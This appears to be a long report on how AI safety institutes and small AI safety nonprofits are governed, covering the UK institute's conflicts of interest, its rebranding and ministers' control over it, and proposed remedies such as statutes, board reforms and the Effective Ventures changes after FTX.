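- Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two founders of DeepMind, had invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First.
- Google had given about $10 million since 2016 to Mila, the research centre that Bengio founded.
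- Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021 and might still have had a financial interest in it.
- David Krueger, a taskforce researcher, had received about $2.3 million from organisations linked to effective altruism.

Christiano's possible conflict of interest is the most serious, because the taskforce expected to test OpenAI's models and he could have gained from a favourable result. Clifford's tie was less direct, since DeepMind's founders had a stake in his company and the article does not say he had one in theirs. Krueger's money came from philanthropists who worry about AI, so it might have affected which dangers he studied, but it gave him no obvious reason to favour a company. The article is hostile to effective altruism throughout and does not show that any of the four changed a decision.

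The department did not answer Byline Times' questions, including the one about Christiano. The taskforce had promised in its first progress report that all appointments would comply with the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy, but the department did not explain what this meant in practice.

The UK government disclosed more about Ian Hogarth's interests than about those of the advisers. When it appointed him in June 2023, it announced in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that he had agreed to measures such as selling personal holdings in companies that built large AI models or safety tools for them. That October, the responsible department's most senior official, Munby (2023), told a House of Lords committee that she and Hogarth had gone through his holdings in detail and were putting measures in place for each one. His declaration of interests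 first became public in October 2024, 16 months after his appointment. No similar declarations seem to exist for the advisers.

### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", which he left to other programmes in his department.

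In 2023 the government listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the social harms that the institute would probably test for early on. Kyle's letter and the institute's later description of its research show how much that original scope changed.

| Subject | In the 2023 plan | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and cyber dangers | Yes | Kept and given more emphasis |
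| AI systems escaping human control | Yes | Kept |
| Manipulation of people's views | Yes | Kept, as research on "human influence" |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Dropped as a focus |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named | Added, with a new criminal misuse team |

The research therefore changed less than the new name suggests. Kyle even argued in his letter that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them. But anyone who had relied on the institute to study discrimination could no longer do so. Kyle gave an assurance that the department would deal with it, but that ended when Burnham abolished the department 17 months later.

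Kyle could give the AI Security Institute orders. He wrote that he had "instructed" it to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from, and that he had launched the criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office. When he wanted the Alan Turing Institute to change direction five months later, he had to write to its chair and mention its funding.

Kyle's letter does not rule out that scientists at the institute suggested some of the changes, but the public evidence indicates that the minister chose between priorities and set the limits. Onwurah's committee received an explanation after the announcement. The advisory board has no recorded part in the decision. The letter cites Bengio as the leader of an international report on AI safety, not as one of the institute's advisers.

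The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, objected more to the UK institute's partners than to the loss of work on bias. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, pointed to the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. She feared that superficial testing "under the banner of security" could help AI systems into military use before they were ready, and wanted evaluations insulated from industry partnerships. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* collects other reactions, including complaints that security is only part of what people mean by AI safety.

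Khlaaf warned about what might happen and gave no example of a test that the institute had softened. The warning is still reasonable, because much of the institute's work with defence and intelligence bodies is likely to be secret, so outsiders would have trouble finding an example if there was one.

### The American and Canadian institutes

The American institute changed more sharply. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. Its budget for 2024–25 was $10 million, an amount Congress could change every year. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, resigned after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*. In June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

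The centre kept its work on cyber, chemical and biological dangers, but Lutnick also told it to guard American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. An organisation that tests AI companies' products and also defends the companies' interests abroad has a conflict built into its mission. Kyle's changes narrowed the British institute's research but did not give it a similar second job.

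Canada's AI safety institute, launched in November 2024, belongs to the federal innovation department. Part of its research goes through CIFAR, a research charity that funds projects proposed by outside scientists, while the National Research Council, a government agency, handles projects that the government directs. A minister who wanted more work on cyber attacks could therefore ask the council for it without choosing CIFAR's projects. The Centre for Future Generations found that the government had budgeted 50 million Canadian dollars for the institute over five years, which was far less than Britain's budget but had a clearer end date.

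This arrangement protects some research from a minister's sudden change of mind, though CIFAR still needs the government to renew its funding. But outside scientists may lack the security clearance or early access to models that they would need for the most sensitive tests.

### Proposed remedies

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, wants to turn the British institute into a regulator. Its proposal, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would require licences for companies that train models using more than a set amount of computing power, for large data centres and for some application developers. An AI Security Board, advised by a Scientific Advisory Group, would set the thresholds and could order a company to shut down a model.

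This would solve the problem of companies that refuse access or ignore findings, but it would do less to limit ministers' control. ControlAI calls the regulator independent but does not specify who would appoint the board, how long members would serve or who could dismiss them. A minister who could replace the whole board would have as much control over it as Kyle had over the institute.

A regulator also has a reason to defend its own decisions. If the institute licensed a model and later found a serious danger in it, it would have to admit it had missed the danger. Britain keeps its air accident investigators separate from the aviation regulator partly for this reason. The institute may be better at finding faults if another body issues the licences.

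The remaining remedies are smaller, and most already exist somewhere in government. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces Britain's official economic forecasts, combines several of them. By law, the chancellor needs the consent of a Commons committee to appoint its chair. The office has complete discretion over how it works, a right to the government information it reasonably needs, and a duty to publish its reports. Parliament also barred it from examining alternatives to the government's policies.

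| Remedy | Who has proposed or used it | Failure it addresses | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A basis in statute | The British government promised it, according to ControlAI | Ministers can rewrite the mission alone | No sign of a bill |
| Conversion into a regulator | ControlAI | Companies can refuse tests or ignore results | No new regulatory power |
| A board with published terms | ControlAI proposes a board, without full terms | Outsiders cannot tell what advisers do | A new vice-chair, but apparently no published terms |
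| Reports to the legislature | Kyle promised to keep Parliament informed; the budget office has a legal duty | Parliament hears after the decision | Depends on ministers |
| Protected funding for several years | Canada's five-year budget is a partial example | Ministers can use money as a threat | A conditional promise until 2030 |
| A duty to publish findings | The budget office | Ministers or companies can hold back bad news | The institute publishes by choice or on request |
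| Conflict rules for advisers | Hogarth's declaration and Sovereign AI's are possible models | Nobody outside can check advisers' interests | No published declarations apparent |

In October 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced measures that might include reporting of serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, replied that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The government was also considering changes to a cyber security bill, but these concerned incidents and defences more than the governance of its AI safety institute.

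#### How the remedies would have worked in 2025

A statute would have restrained Kyle only if Parliament had written it narrowly. If an Act had required the institute to study discrimination, he would have had to amend it before dropping the subject, and MPs could have debated the change. If the Act had only required the institute to study "risks from advanced AI", he could have dropped the subject as easily as he did without a statute, just as a charity with broad purposes can change its research without breaking the law.

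Protected funding alone would have made no difference, because Kyle never needed to threaten the budget. It would matter if ministers lost the power to give orders. The Alan Turing Institute was legally independent and still gave way to its funder, so an Act that freed the AI Security Institute from instructions but left its funding to be decided each year might only replace those instructions with informal pressure.

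Regular reports to Parliament would have given MPs a record to compare with the new plan. They would be more useful if the institute had to list the research it had stopped and who decided to stop it, since annual reports usually focus on an organisation's achievements.

A board with published terms could have had the right to see the plan before the announcement and to publish its opinion of it. Kyle could still have overruled the board, but he would have had to do so openly, and Bengio and the other advisers would have had to take a position that people could later hold them to.

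A duty to publish is harder to judge because the clearest recent case went well. In November 2026 de Zoete and Burnikell warned Burnham in a letter that AI capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to control them. They also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute published the letter on 30 November at Burnham's request, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

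The warning suited Burnham, who wanted to make AI safety a priority of Britain's G20 presidency. A prime minister about to announce a large investment by an AI company might have preferred to keep the warning private. A legal duty to publish would matter most in that case. It could set a deadline, allow the institute to remove dangerous technical details, and require the institute to disclose how many findings it had withheld.

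### What independence could cost

The main objection to these remedies is that the institute is useful because it is close to power. Burnham had been talking to the institute in the days before he quoted its letter to a parliamentary committee. An independent body could write the same letter, but its directors might wait longer for a meeting.

 

The institute also needs secret information. The government argued in 2023 that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A chemist who tests whether a model could help someone make a weapon needs to know which details are dangerous, and the security services may be reluctant to share those details with a body that has a duty to publish.

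Companies' cooperation is the hardest part of the objection to answer. In September 2026 news organisations reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. That month the institute wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he credited "the conversations we've had".

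Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* goes further, stating that the Trump administration had blocked testers outside the US. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. If Narayan's account is right, political contacts helped solve a problem that an independent research body might have struggled to solve alone. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder.

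The same episode also weakens the objection, because the institute was in the prime minister's office when the trouble began and this did not guarantee its access. A British licensing law might have given companies a stronger reason to cooperate, since they would risk losing British customers if they refused. But companies could not have obeyed both governments if the American government had forbidden what the British government required.

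Good research may attract companies as well. Some told the Centre for Future Generations that they chose to work with the British institute because it did the best work. This evidence is anecdotal and dates from 2024, before the American restrictions, but it suggests that independence won't necessarily drive companies away if the institute keeps its scientists.

The European Union's AI Office both regulates AI companies and acts as a safety institute. The Centre for Future Generations warned that this dual role could make it harder to win companies' trust, and found that the office had no head of its AI safety unit more than 104 days after its launch. Britain's taskforce had recruited prominent researchers within 81 days. Slow European hiring rules may explain much of the difference, so the delay is weak evidence that regulators in general make poor safety institutes.

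Most of the proposed remedies do not require the institute to leave the centre of government. Britain's air accident investigators belong to the transport department, but the law protects their investigations from interference and they publish what they find. Parliament could similarly leave the AI Security Institute in the Cabinet Office while protecting its findings and requiring ministers to publish their instructions to it. That would preserve most of the institute's access and be a sensible first step, whether or not Britain later created a separate regulator.

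### Independence from ministers, companies and the security services

Freedom from ministers would not make the institute independent of AI companies. Without ministers' support or a legal right to test models, it would depend even more on the companies' goodwill. A director might soften a report for fear of losing access to the next model, even if no minister was involved, and a legal right to test would reduce that fear.

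The institute also recruits from the companies it tests. Leung led the governance team at OpenAI, and the institute's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The 2023 plan provided for companies to lend it staff. Rules on shareholdings, recusal and jobs after leaving the institute would address these ties better than a new statute about ministers, and they should cover advisers as well as employees.

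The security services are a separate source of influence. Adam Beaumont, the interim director before de Zoete, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and returned there in 2026. His career also included advising on security and defence policy, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. His experience was clearly useful for testing cyber dangers. It might also have made him more inclined to study threats that intelligence agencies already understood, although there is no public evidence that it did.

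Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can read secret material, could check a sample of the findings the institute withholds. Its members could then tell other MPs whether the institute had kept back instructions for making a weapon or only an embarrassing result. A duty to publish would have limited effect if the agencies decided which findings were too dangerous to release, and neither a licensing system nor a ban on company shares would help prevent unjustified withholding.

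## Choosing remedies for independent AI safety organisations

An independent nonprofit can adopt most remedies without legislation, because its board can usually amend the bylaws and decide how it meets. But it can also adopt a policy quickly and never use it. An organisation needs to know which failure it has before choosing a remedy. Term limits, for example, would not help a board that hears of decisions three months late.

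### What Effective Ventures changed after FTX

Effective Ventures, GovAI's former sponsor, has given an unusually full account of its reforms. By November 2022 its British and American charities housed about a dozen projects, including GovAI and Longview. Zach Robinson, who became chief executive of the American charity in January 2023, writes in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* that the projects had little management oversight. Neither charity had a chief executive then, so the two boards made executive decisions. In 2022 some projects spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid.

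After FTX collapsed, the charities made several changes:

- Each hired a chief executive, along with more experienced finance and legal staff.
- Staff could contact both boards anonymously, and had several named people to whom they could report misconduct.
- New board members had to declare investments, gifts and close relationships. The boards also began asking about conflicts of interest whenever they voted.
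- The charities checked the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000, and set rules to stop projects from running out of money without warning.
- Every member of both boards left, and new people took their places.

This took a lot of time and money. Even after the chief executives arrived, the boards met for an hour twice a week for many months. A law firm's investigation and related work cost more than $750,000 in legal fees. The firm found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud at FTX, but the charities did not publish the details.

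Robinson helped to make the changes he describes, but he acknowledges their limits. He thinks the new donor checks would probably still have missed the fraud, because they rely mainly on existing legal cases and reports of misbehaviour. He also ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the projects his charity oversaw. He would have preferred someone else to take one of the jobs, but a long search found nobody suitable.

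The complete turnover of the boards is hard to interpret. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*, a critical post about the movement's leaders and FTX's founder, objects to calling the turnover "institutional reform", because one member, Becca Kagan, had resigned over a lack of reform. Robinson himself lists disagreement with the board among the reasons for the departures. An outsider who counted only new members could therefore mistake a critic's resignation for a sign of reform.

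The decision to break up the charities probably mattered most for overseeing research. Their board members had worked longer hours than most nonprofit directors but had less time for each project. GovAI's four directors now oversee one organisation. The other reforms mostly concerned money, conduct and legal risk rather than what the projects studied.

*Project on organizational reforms in EA* (Wise, Gooen and Donald, 2023) describes a separate search for reforms across the whole movement, which took about two person-months and included some 20 interviews in six countries. The three found few reforms that were clearly worthwhile, because thoughtful people often disagreed about whether an idea would help or do harm. They sent advice on board membership to two large organisations that were already reviewing their boards, and left most of the larger projects on their list to others. Wise worked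 at the Centre for Effective Altruism and Donald at Open Philanthropy, so both knew the institutions well but were hardly outsiders.

### Remedies for weak authority

A board with every legal power may still have no say over research because nobody has written down which decisions need its vote. The Good Governance Project, which advises organisations linked to effective altruism, interviewed about 30 founders, board members and staff for *Unweirding Boards*. Only a handful of their organisations were explicit about who decides what, and some had no governing board. The interviews were informal, and the project has some reason to find problems because it helps boards solve them.

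The simplest remedy is a list of decisions that the chief executive cannot make alone. Karnofsky would include agreements that limit the board's own powers. A research organisation could add closing any project that employs more than a fifth of its staff and signing any contract that lets a customer block publication. Such a list takes a few hours to write and will delay some decisions. Meta's Oversight Board is the best evidence that binding votes can work, though only on the matters listed.

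Few chief executives would let an advisory council bind them. A less demanding remedy is to require the institute to answer the council's advice in writing and publish both the advice and the reply. This would only combine Meta's duty to reply to its board with AGMAI's practice of publishing its advice. The main drawback is that advisers may write less candidly if their advice will be public, though they could give confidential details separately.

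### Remedies for poor information

Karnofsky recommends that boards regularly meet without the chief executive or other employees. The chair should schedule these sessions automatically, because a member who has to ask for one appears to have a complaint. They take perhaps half an hour per meeting. But a closed session is of little use if the members know only what the chief executive has told them.

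For this reason Karnofsky also suggests a staff liaison, a board member who talks to employees often, offers them confidentiality and holds regular office hours. He has seen this help somewhat, though he offers no data. The liaison could also help review the chief executive by interviewing the people who report to her. Karnofsky finds such reviews useful but warns that staff often hold back even when a board member promises them anonymity.

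Protected reporting channels are for more serious problems. Schuett and colleagues stress that employees must know about the channel and trust it, and that at least one board member needs relevant experience. They warn that a badly run channel could easily make things worse. Effective Ventures told its staff that it could not promise absolute confidentiality, because an investigation might require it to reveal who had complained. In an organisation with 25 employees, colleagues may guess who complained even if the name is withheld.

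A board also needs to compare its sources of information. Schuett and colleagues expect managers' reports to be too positive and whistleblowers' reports to be too negative, and they trust internal auditors and outside reviewers most. Few small nonprofits have internal auditors, but a board could pay an independent researcher to examine one project a year.

### Remedies for lack of time

On a large board, each member can easily assume that someone else has read the papers. Karnofsky thinks even ten seats is a lot. Boards can also be too small. The reformed boards at Effective Ventures had four and three members, which Robinson considered fewer than ideal because one resignation or conflict of interest could make it hard for a board to act. He planned a board of five for the Centre for Effective Altruism.

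A board can give each member a task at no cost. One member can review the accounts while another follows the largest research project. Karnofsky would also make a chair or lead independent director responsible for checking that the board does its job. The board should occasionally rotate the tasks, because a specialist may miss something that the others no longer look for.

Paying members for their hours costs more, but makes it easier to ask them to do the work. Axon paid members of its former ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, according to Schuett and colleagues. At those rates, a director who attended four meetings in a year would receive $25,000. Robinson thinks payment is worth considering, but notes that paying charity trustees in the UK is extremely difficult. Axon's experience is weak evidence for payment, because its paid members still did not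 hear about the school drones in time to advise on them.

### Remedies for dependence

Term limits let a board replace a member who is a friend without dismissing them. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms and can renew twice, for a maximum of nine years. Schuett and colleagues describe these limits but don't test whether they improve decisions. A drawback of frequent changes is that new members must learn the organisation's history.

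Control over appointments is more important, and Karnofsky would keep it away from the chief executive. *Open board recruitment should be a norm* proposes recruiting board members openly. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay describes a housing co-operative with eight board seats. Outside institutions appointed two members, the whole co-operative elected two, and each of its four houses had one representative. The commenter admired the results, especially the outside appointees. A research nonprofit could let its staff, a university and another evaluator nominate one director each, though it would have to explain to the three directors that their role was not to represent their nominators.

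Recusal deals with conflicts that remain after careful appointments. Board members at Effective Ventures now recuse themselves more readily and are more comfortable suggesting that colleagues do. But Robinson worries that they do it too often, and people who know a small field well tend to have friends and past jobs in it. If two members of a three-person board recuse themselves, only one is left to decide.

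Funding from several sources is harder to arrange than any of these. Wise and colleagues thought a wider range of funders would be more clearly beneficial than most reforms but harder to achieve, because an organisation cannot gain new donors just by deciding to. Unrestricted grants lasting several years may be a more realistic request, though the funder gives up some control and may be slow to leave a failing organisation. Evidence from life scientists supports long grants, and twelve months' notice would protect an evaluator's board in much the same way.

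An organisation can evade any of these remedies while appearing to comply, so for each remedy the table lists the document that would show whether it works.

| Remedy | How an organisation could evade it | Document to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Binding vote on listed matters | Split a large decision into several small ones | Minutes in which the board changed or refused a proposal |
| Written answers to advice | Ask for the advice after deciding | Dated advice and the reply to it |
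| Sessions without the chief executive | Hold them with nothing to discuss | Minutes, and questions sent to her afterwards |
| Direct access to staff | Let her choose whom the liaison meets | The liaison's yearly note on how many staff they saw |
| Protected reporting | Send every report through a manager | A yearly count of reports and outcomes, without names |
| Fewer members | Move the real discussion to an informal group | Attendance records and board papers |
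| Assigned tasks | Assign the accounts to someone and research to nobody | A list of tasks, with each member's report |
| Paid hours | Pay so much that members fear losing the post | Fees and hours worked |
| Term limits | Renew everyone automatically | Appointment dates and reasons for each renewal |
| Appointments outside the chief executive's control | Let her draw up the shortlist | The advertisement and a record of who proposed each candidate |
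| Recusal | Let the conflicted member shape the proposal before leaving | Minutes of who left, and at what point |
| Several funders | Count donors who all follow the same adviser | Revenue from each large funder, and who advised it |
| Unrestricted grants for several years | Let the funder state its wishes by telephone | The grant agreement, with its end date and notice period |

Some of these documents contain confidential details, but an organisation can usually publish a short extract.

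### Which ethics board designs suit a small nonprofit

Schuett and colleagues wrote their paper for companies that build the most advanced AI systems, and argue that no single design suits all of them. They base their argument on a few existing boards and do not compare results. Their five design choices are still a useful checklist for an AI safety organisation that wants an active advisory council.

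An organisation first has to choose what its board will be responsible for. Schuett and colleagues suggest advising the directors, overseeing the release of models and research, helping to assess risks, reviewing how the company manages risk, interpreting its ethical principles and hearing from whistleblowers. A small nonprofit's council could sensibly advise on research priorities and review publications that might help criminals. A full review of risk management takes expertise and time that most part-time members lack.

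A board's legal structure determines whether its decisions are binding. An external board can be a separate legal entity with a contract that makes its decisions binding. Meta pays a trust, which funds a company that hires the Oversight Board's members, at a cost of $20 million a year. An internal board consists of employees, who can more easily learn what is happening, but managers can disband the board or make its members' lives difficult. Neither suits a nonprofit with 25 staff, which would do better with a few outsiders whose rights are written into its bylaws.

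Schuett and colleagues point out that a single board could contract with more than one company, which would spread the cost and help its members gain experience. Several small evaluators might be able to share an external council in the same way. The council's members would see confidential plans from organisations that compete for grants, so they would need strict rules on what they could repeat.

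The advice on membership applies to organisations of almost any size. A special committee should usually choose the first members, because a bad start can destroy the board, and the board should choose their successors. Removing a member should require a special reason and a large majority, and should never be a punishment for the member's decisions. Senior people may find it easier to get information and a hearing, but junior people often do the work. A small council could therefore combine one well-known scientist with three researchers who have time to read.

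A council's decision-making rules can prevent it from acting. If a council of ten needs six members present and five are usually travelling, it will seldom decide anything. If only the chief executive can call a meeting, the council cannot respond to an emergency she does not want to discuss. Any two members of a small council should therefore be able to call a meeting. Schuett and colleagues consider letting a company's directors override its ethics board if they reach the same majority as the board did. A nonprofit could adapt this by requiring its directors to vote before rejecting the council's unanimous advice.

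The last choice is how to fund oversight. A company that pays its ethics board directly can use the money as leverage, which is why Meta funds the trust several years in advance. A small nonprofit could set aside $10,000 a year for an outside review and let the council choose the reviewer and the project. Schuett and colleagues see an ethics board as an extra layer of defence. They warn that employees may assess risks less carefully if they expect the board to catch mistakes, so the council should tell staff exactly what it has and has not checked.

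### Repairing an evaluator with 25 staff

A hypothetical evaluator has 25 staff and receives $5 million a year, 60% of it from one funder. Its advisory council of ten famous people has not met in a year. Its board consists of the founder, who is also the chief executive, and four people she chose.

The board should change first, although the funder's share is the most alarming figure. The funder is currently the only body that can refuse the founder anything, so if she replaced half of its money with small grants before changing the board, she would answer to almost nobody. If she revived the council first, the board could ignore its advice. Starting with a reporting channel for staff could do real damage, because an employee might confide in a director who then told the founder.

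The evaluator should therefore first change how it chooses its board. Before any new directors join, the current ones should amend the bylaws to remove the founder's vote on appointments and introduce three-year terms. Removing a director, or changing these rules again, should require four votes out of five. Otherwise, the founder and two allies could remove two critical newcomers by three votes to two. Three votes should still be enough to dismiss her as chief executive.

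Two of the four directors she chose should then step down. A committee of one remaining director, one researcher elected by the staff and one person from another organisation can advertise the seats and propose two candidates. The board would have to explain any rejection in writing. A third director should be replaced within 18 months, giving new directors a majority while keeping one who remembers the evaluator's early years.

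The founder may not want any of this, so the funder can ask for it when the grant comes up for renewal. The funder should ask for an open process but stay out of the choice of candidates, so that it doesn't take over the founder's role of choosing the evaluator's board.

The second change is to give the board better information, starting at the newcomers' first meeting. One of them becomes the staff liaison and speaks to each employee for 20 minutes a year, which takes a little over eight hours. Every board meeting includes a session without the founder. Staff can now use a reporting channel with less risk, because at least two directors do not owe their seats to her.

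Next, the board lists the decisions reserved for its vote. In an organisation with 25 staff, the board would need to vote on closing any project that employs more than five people and on signing any contract that restricts publication. The board writes this list after its membership changes because the original directors would probably have approved whatever the founder proposed. It does so soon after the change because the new members will learn more from one real decision than from several presentations.

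Changes to the council can wait until the board is ready to use its advice. The chair then asks all ten members whether they will read two research plans and attend two meetings a year. If three agree, they become the council, and the website can list the other seven as supporters. The founder replies to the council's advice in writing, and the evaluator publishes the advice and the reply.

Reducing dependence on the funder takes longest. To cut the funder's share of revenue to 40% while keeping all $3 million, the evaluator would have to raise its other income from $2 million to $4.5 million, for a total of $7.5 million. If it stayed the same size, it would have to replace $1 million of the main funder's money with money from elsewhere. Either could take years, and new donors may bring financial ties to AI companies. The board should therefore ask for twelve months' notice now and look for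 new donors gradually.

### Whether small organisations can afford this

Many founders interviewed for *Unweirding Boards* saw governance as a distraction from fundraising and the work itself. Those whose organisations had matured often wished they had invested in it earlier. These founders may remember the benefits of governance more clearly than the time it took. Interviews with surviving organisations also leave out any that ran out of money after spending too long on bylaws.

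The invented evaluator's overhead would be modest. If five directors each spent 24 hours a year on four meetings and the reading for them, together they would spend 120 hours. The liaison's conversations would take about eight hours of the director's time and eight of the staff's, and preparing papers might take 80 more. The total of 216 hours is about 0.5% of the 42,500 hours that 25 full-time employees work in a year. Recruiting directors would add to this in the first year. Paying the four outside directors at Axon's rates would cost $100,000, or 2% of revenue, so the evaluator might reasonably wait to pay them until it had trouble finding directors with enough time.

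A nonprofit with three employees can manage with much less. It might start with a closed session at each meeting, a question about conflicts of interest before each vote and a short list of decisions reserved for the board. A later post in the same series, *Unweirding Boards*, argues that organisations should invest in governance only where it solves real problems. The Good Governance Project offers free governance reviews to organisations linked to effective altruism. An evaluator should probably strengthen its governance earlier than other nonprofits of its size, because governments and the public may rely on its findings long before it has 25 staff.

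### Whether a stronger board could be captured or choose badly

A board that is independent of its founder can still fall under someone else's influence. Independent directors may all come from the main funder's circle, or a group of three may keep appointing people who agree with them. Schuett and colleagues leave open who should oversee a powerful ethics board. They mention a central body that would oversee several boards, but that body could be captured too. Dividing nominations among several institutions seems more practical, because no single one could fill a majority of the seats.

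Protection from removal has a similar drawback. The four-vote rule protects critical newcomers from the founder, but it would also protect a careless director or one who cared mainly about a rival organisation. Fixed three-year terms limit how long such a director can stay. If the board published the reasons for major votes, staff and funders could also see whether a director's arguments kept favouring the same outside interest.

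A stronger board may also make worse research decisions than the founder would. Directors who only partly understand a project may continue it because they like its aims, or reject an unusual idea because they cannot explain it to a donor. None of these remedies makes anyone better at predicting which research will succeed, so directors have another reason to leave methods to the researchers.

Bylaws can make a mistaken vote easier to reverse. Suppose the founder wants to close a project employing six people and the board sends the plan back with questions. If the board is wrong, the organisation loses about three months before the next meeting. If the founder is wrong and nobody stops her, the team may leave and the work may be impossible to restart. To keep a doubtful project from continuing indefinitely, the bylaws could allow the closure at the second meeting unless four directors still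 oppose it.
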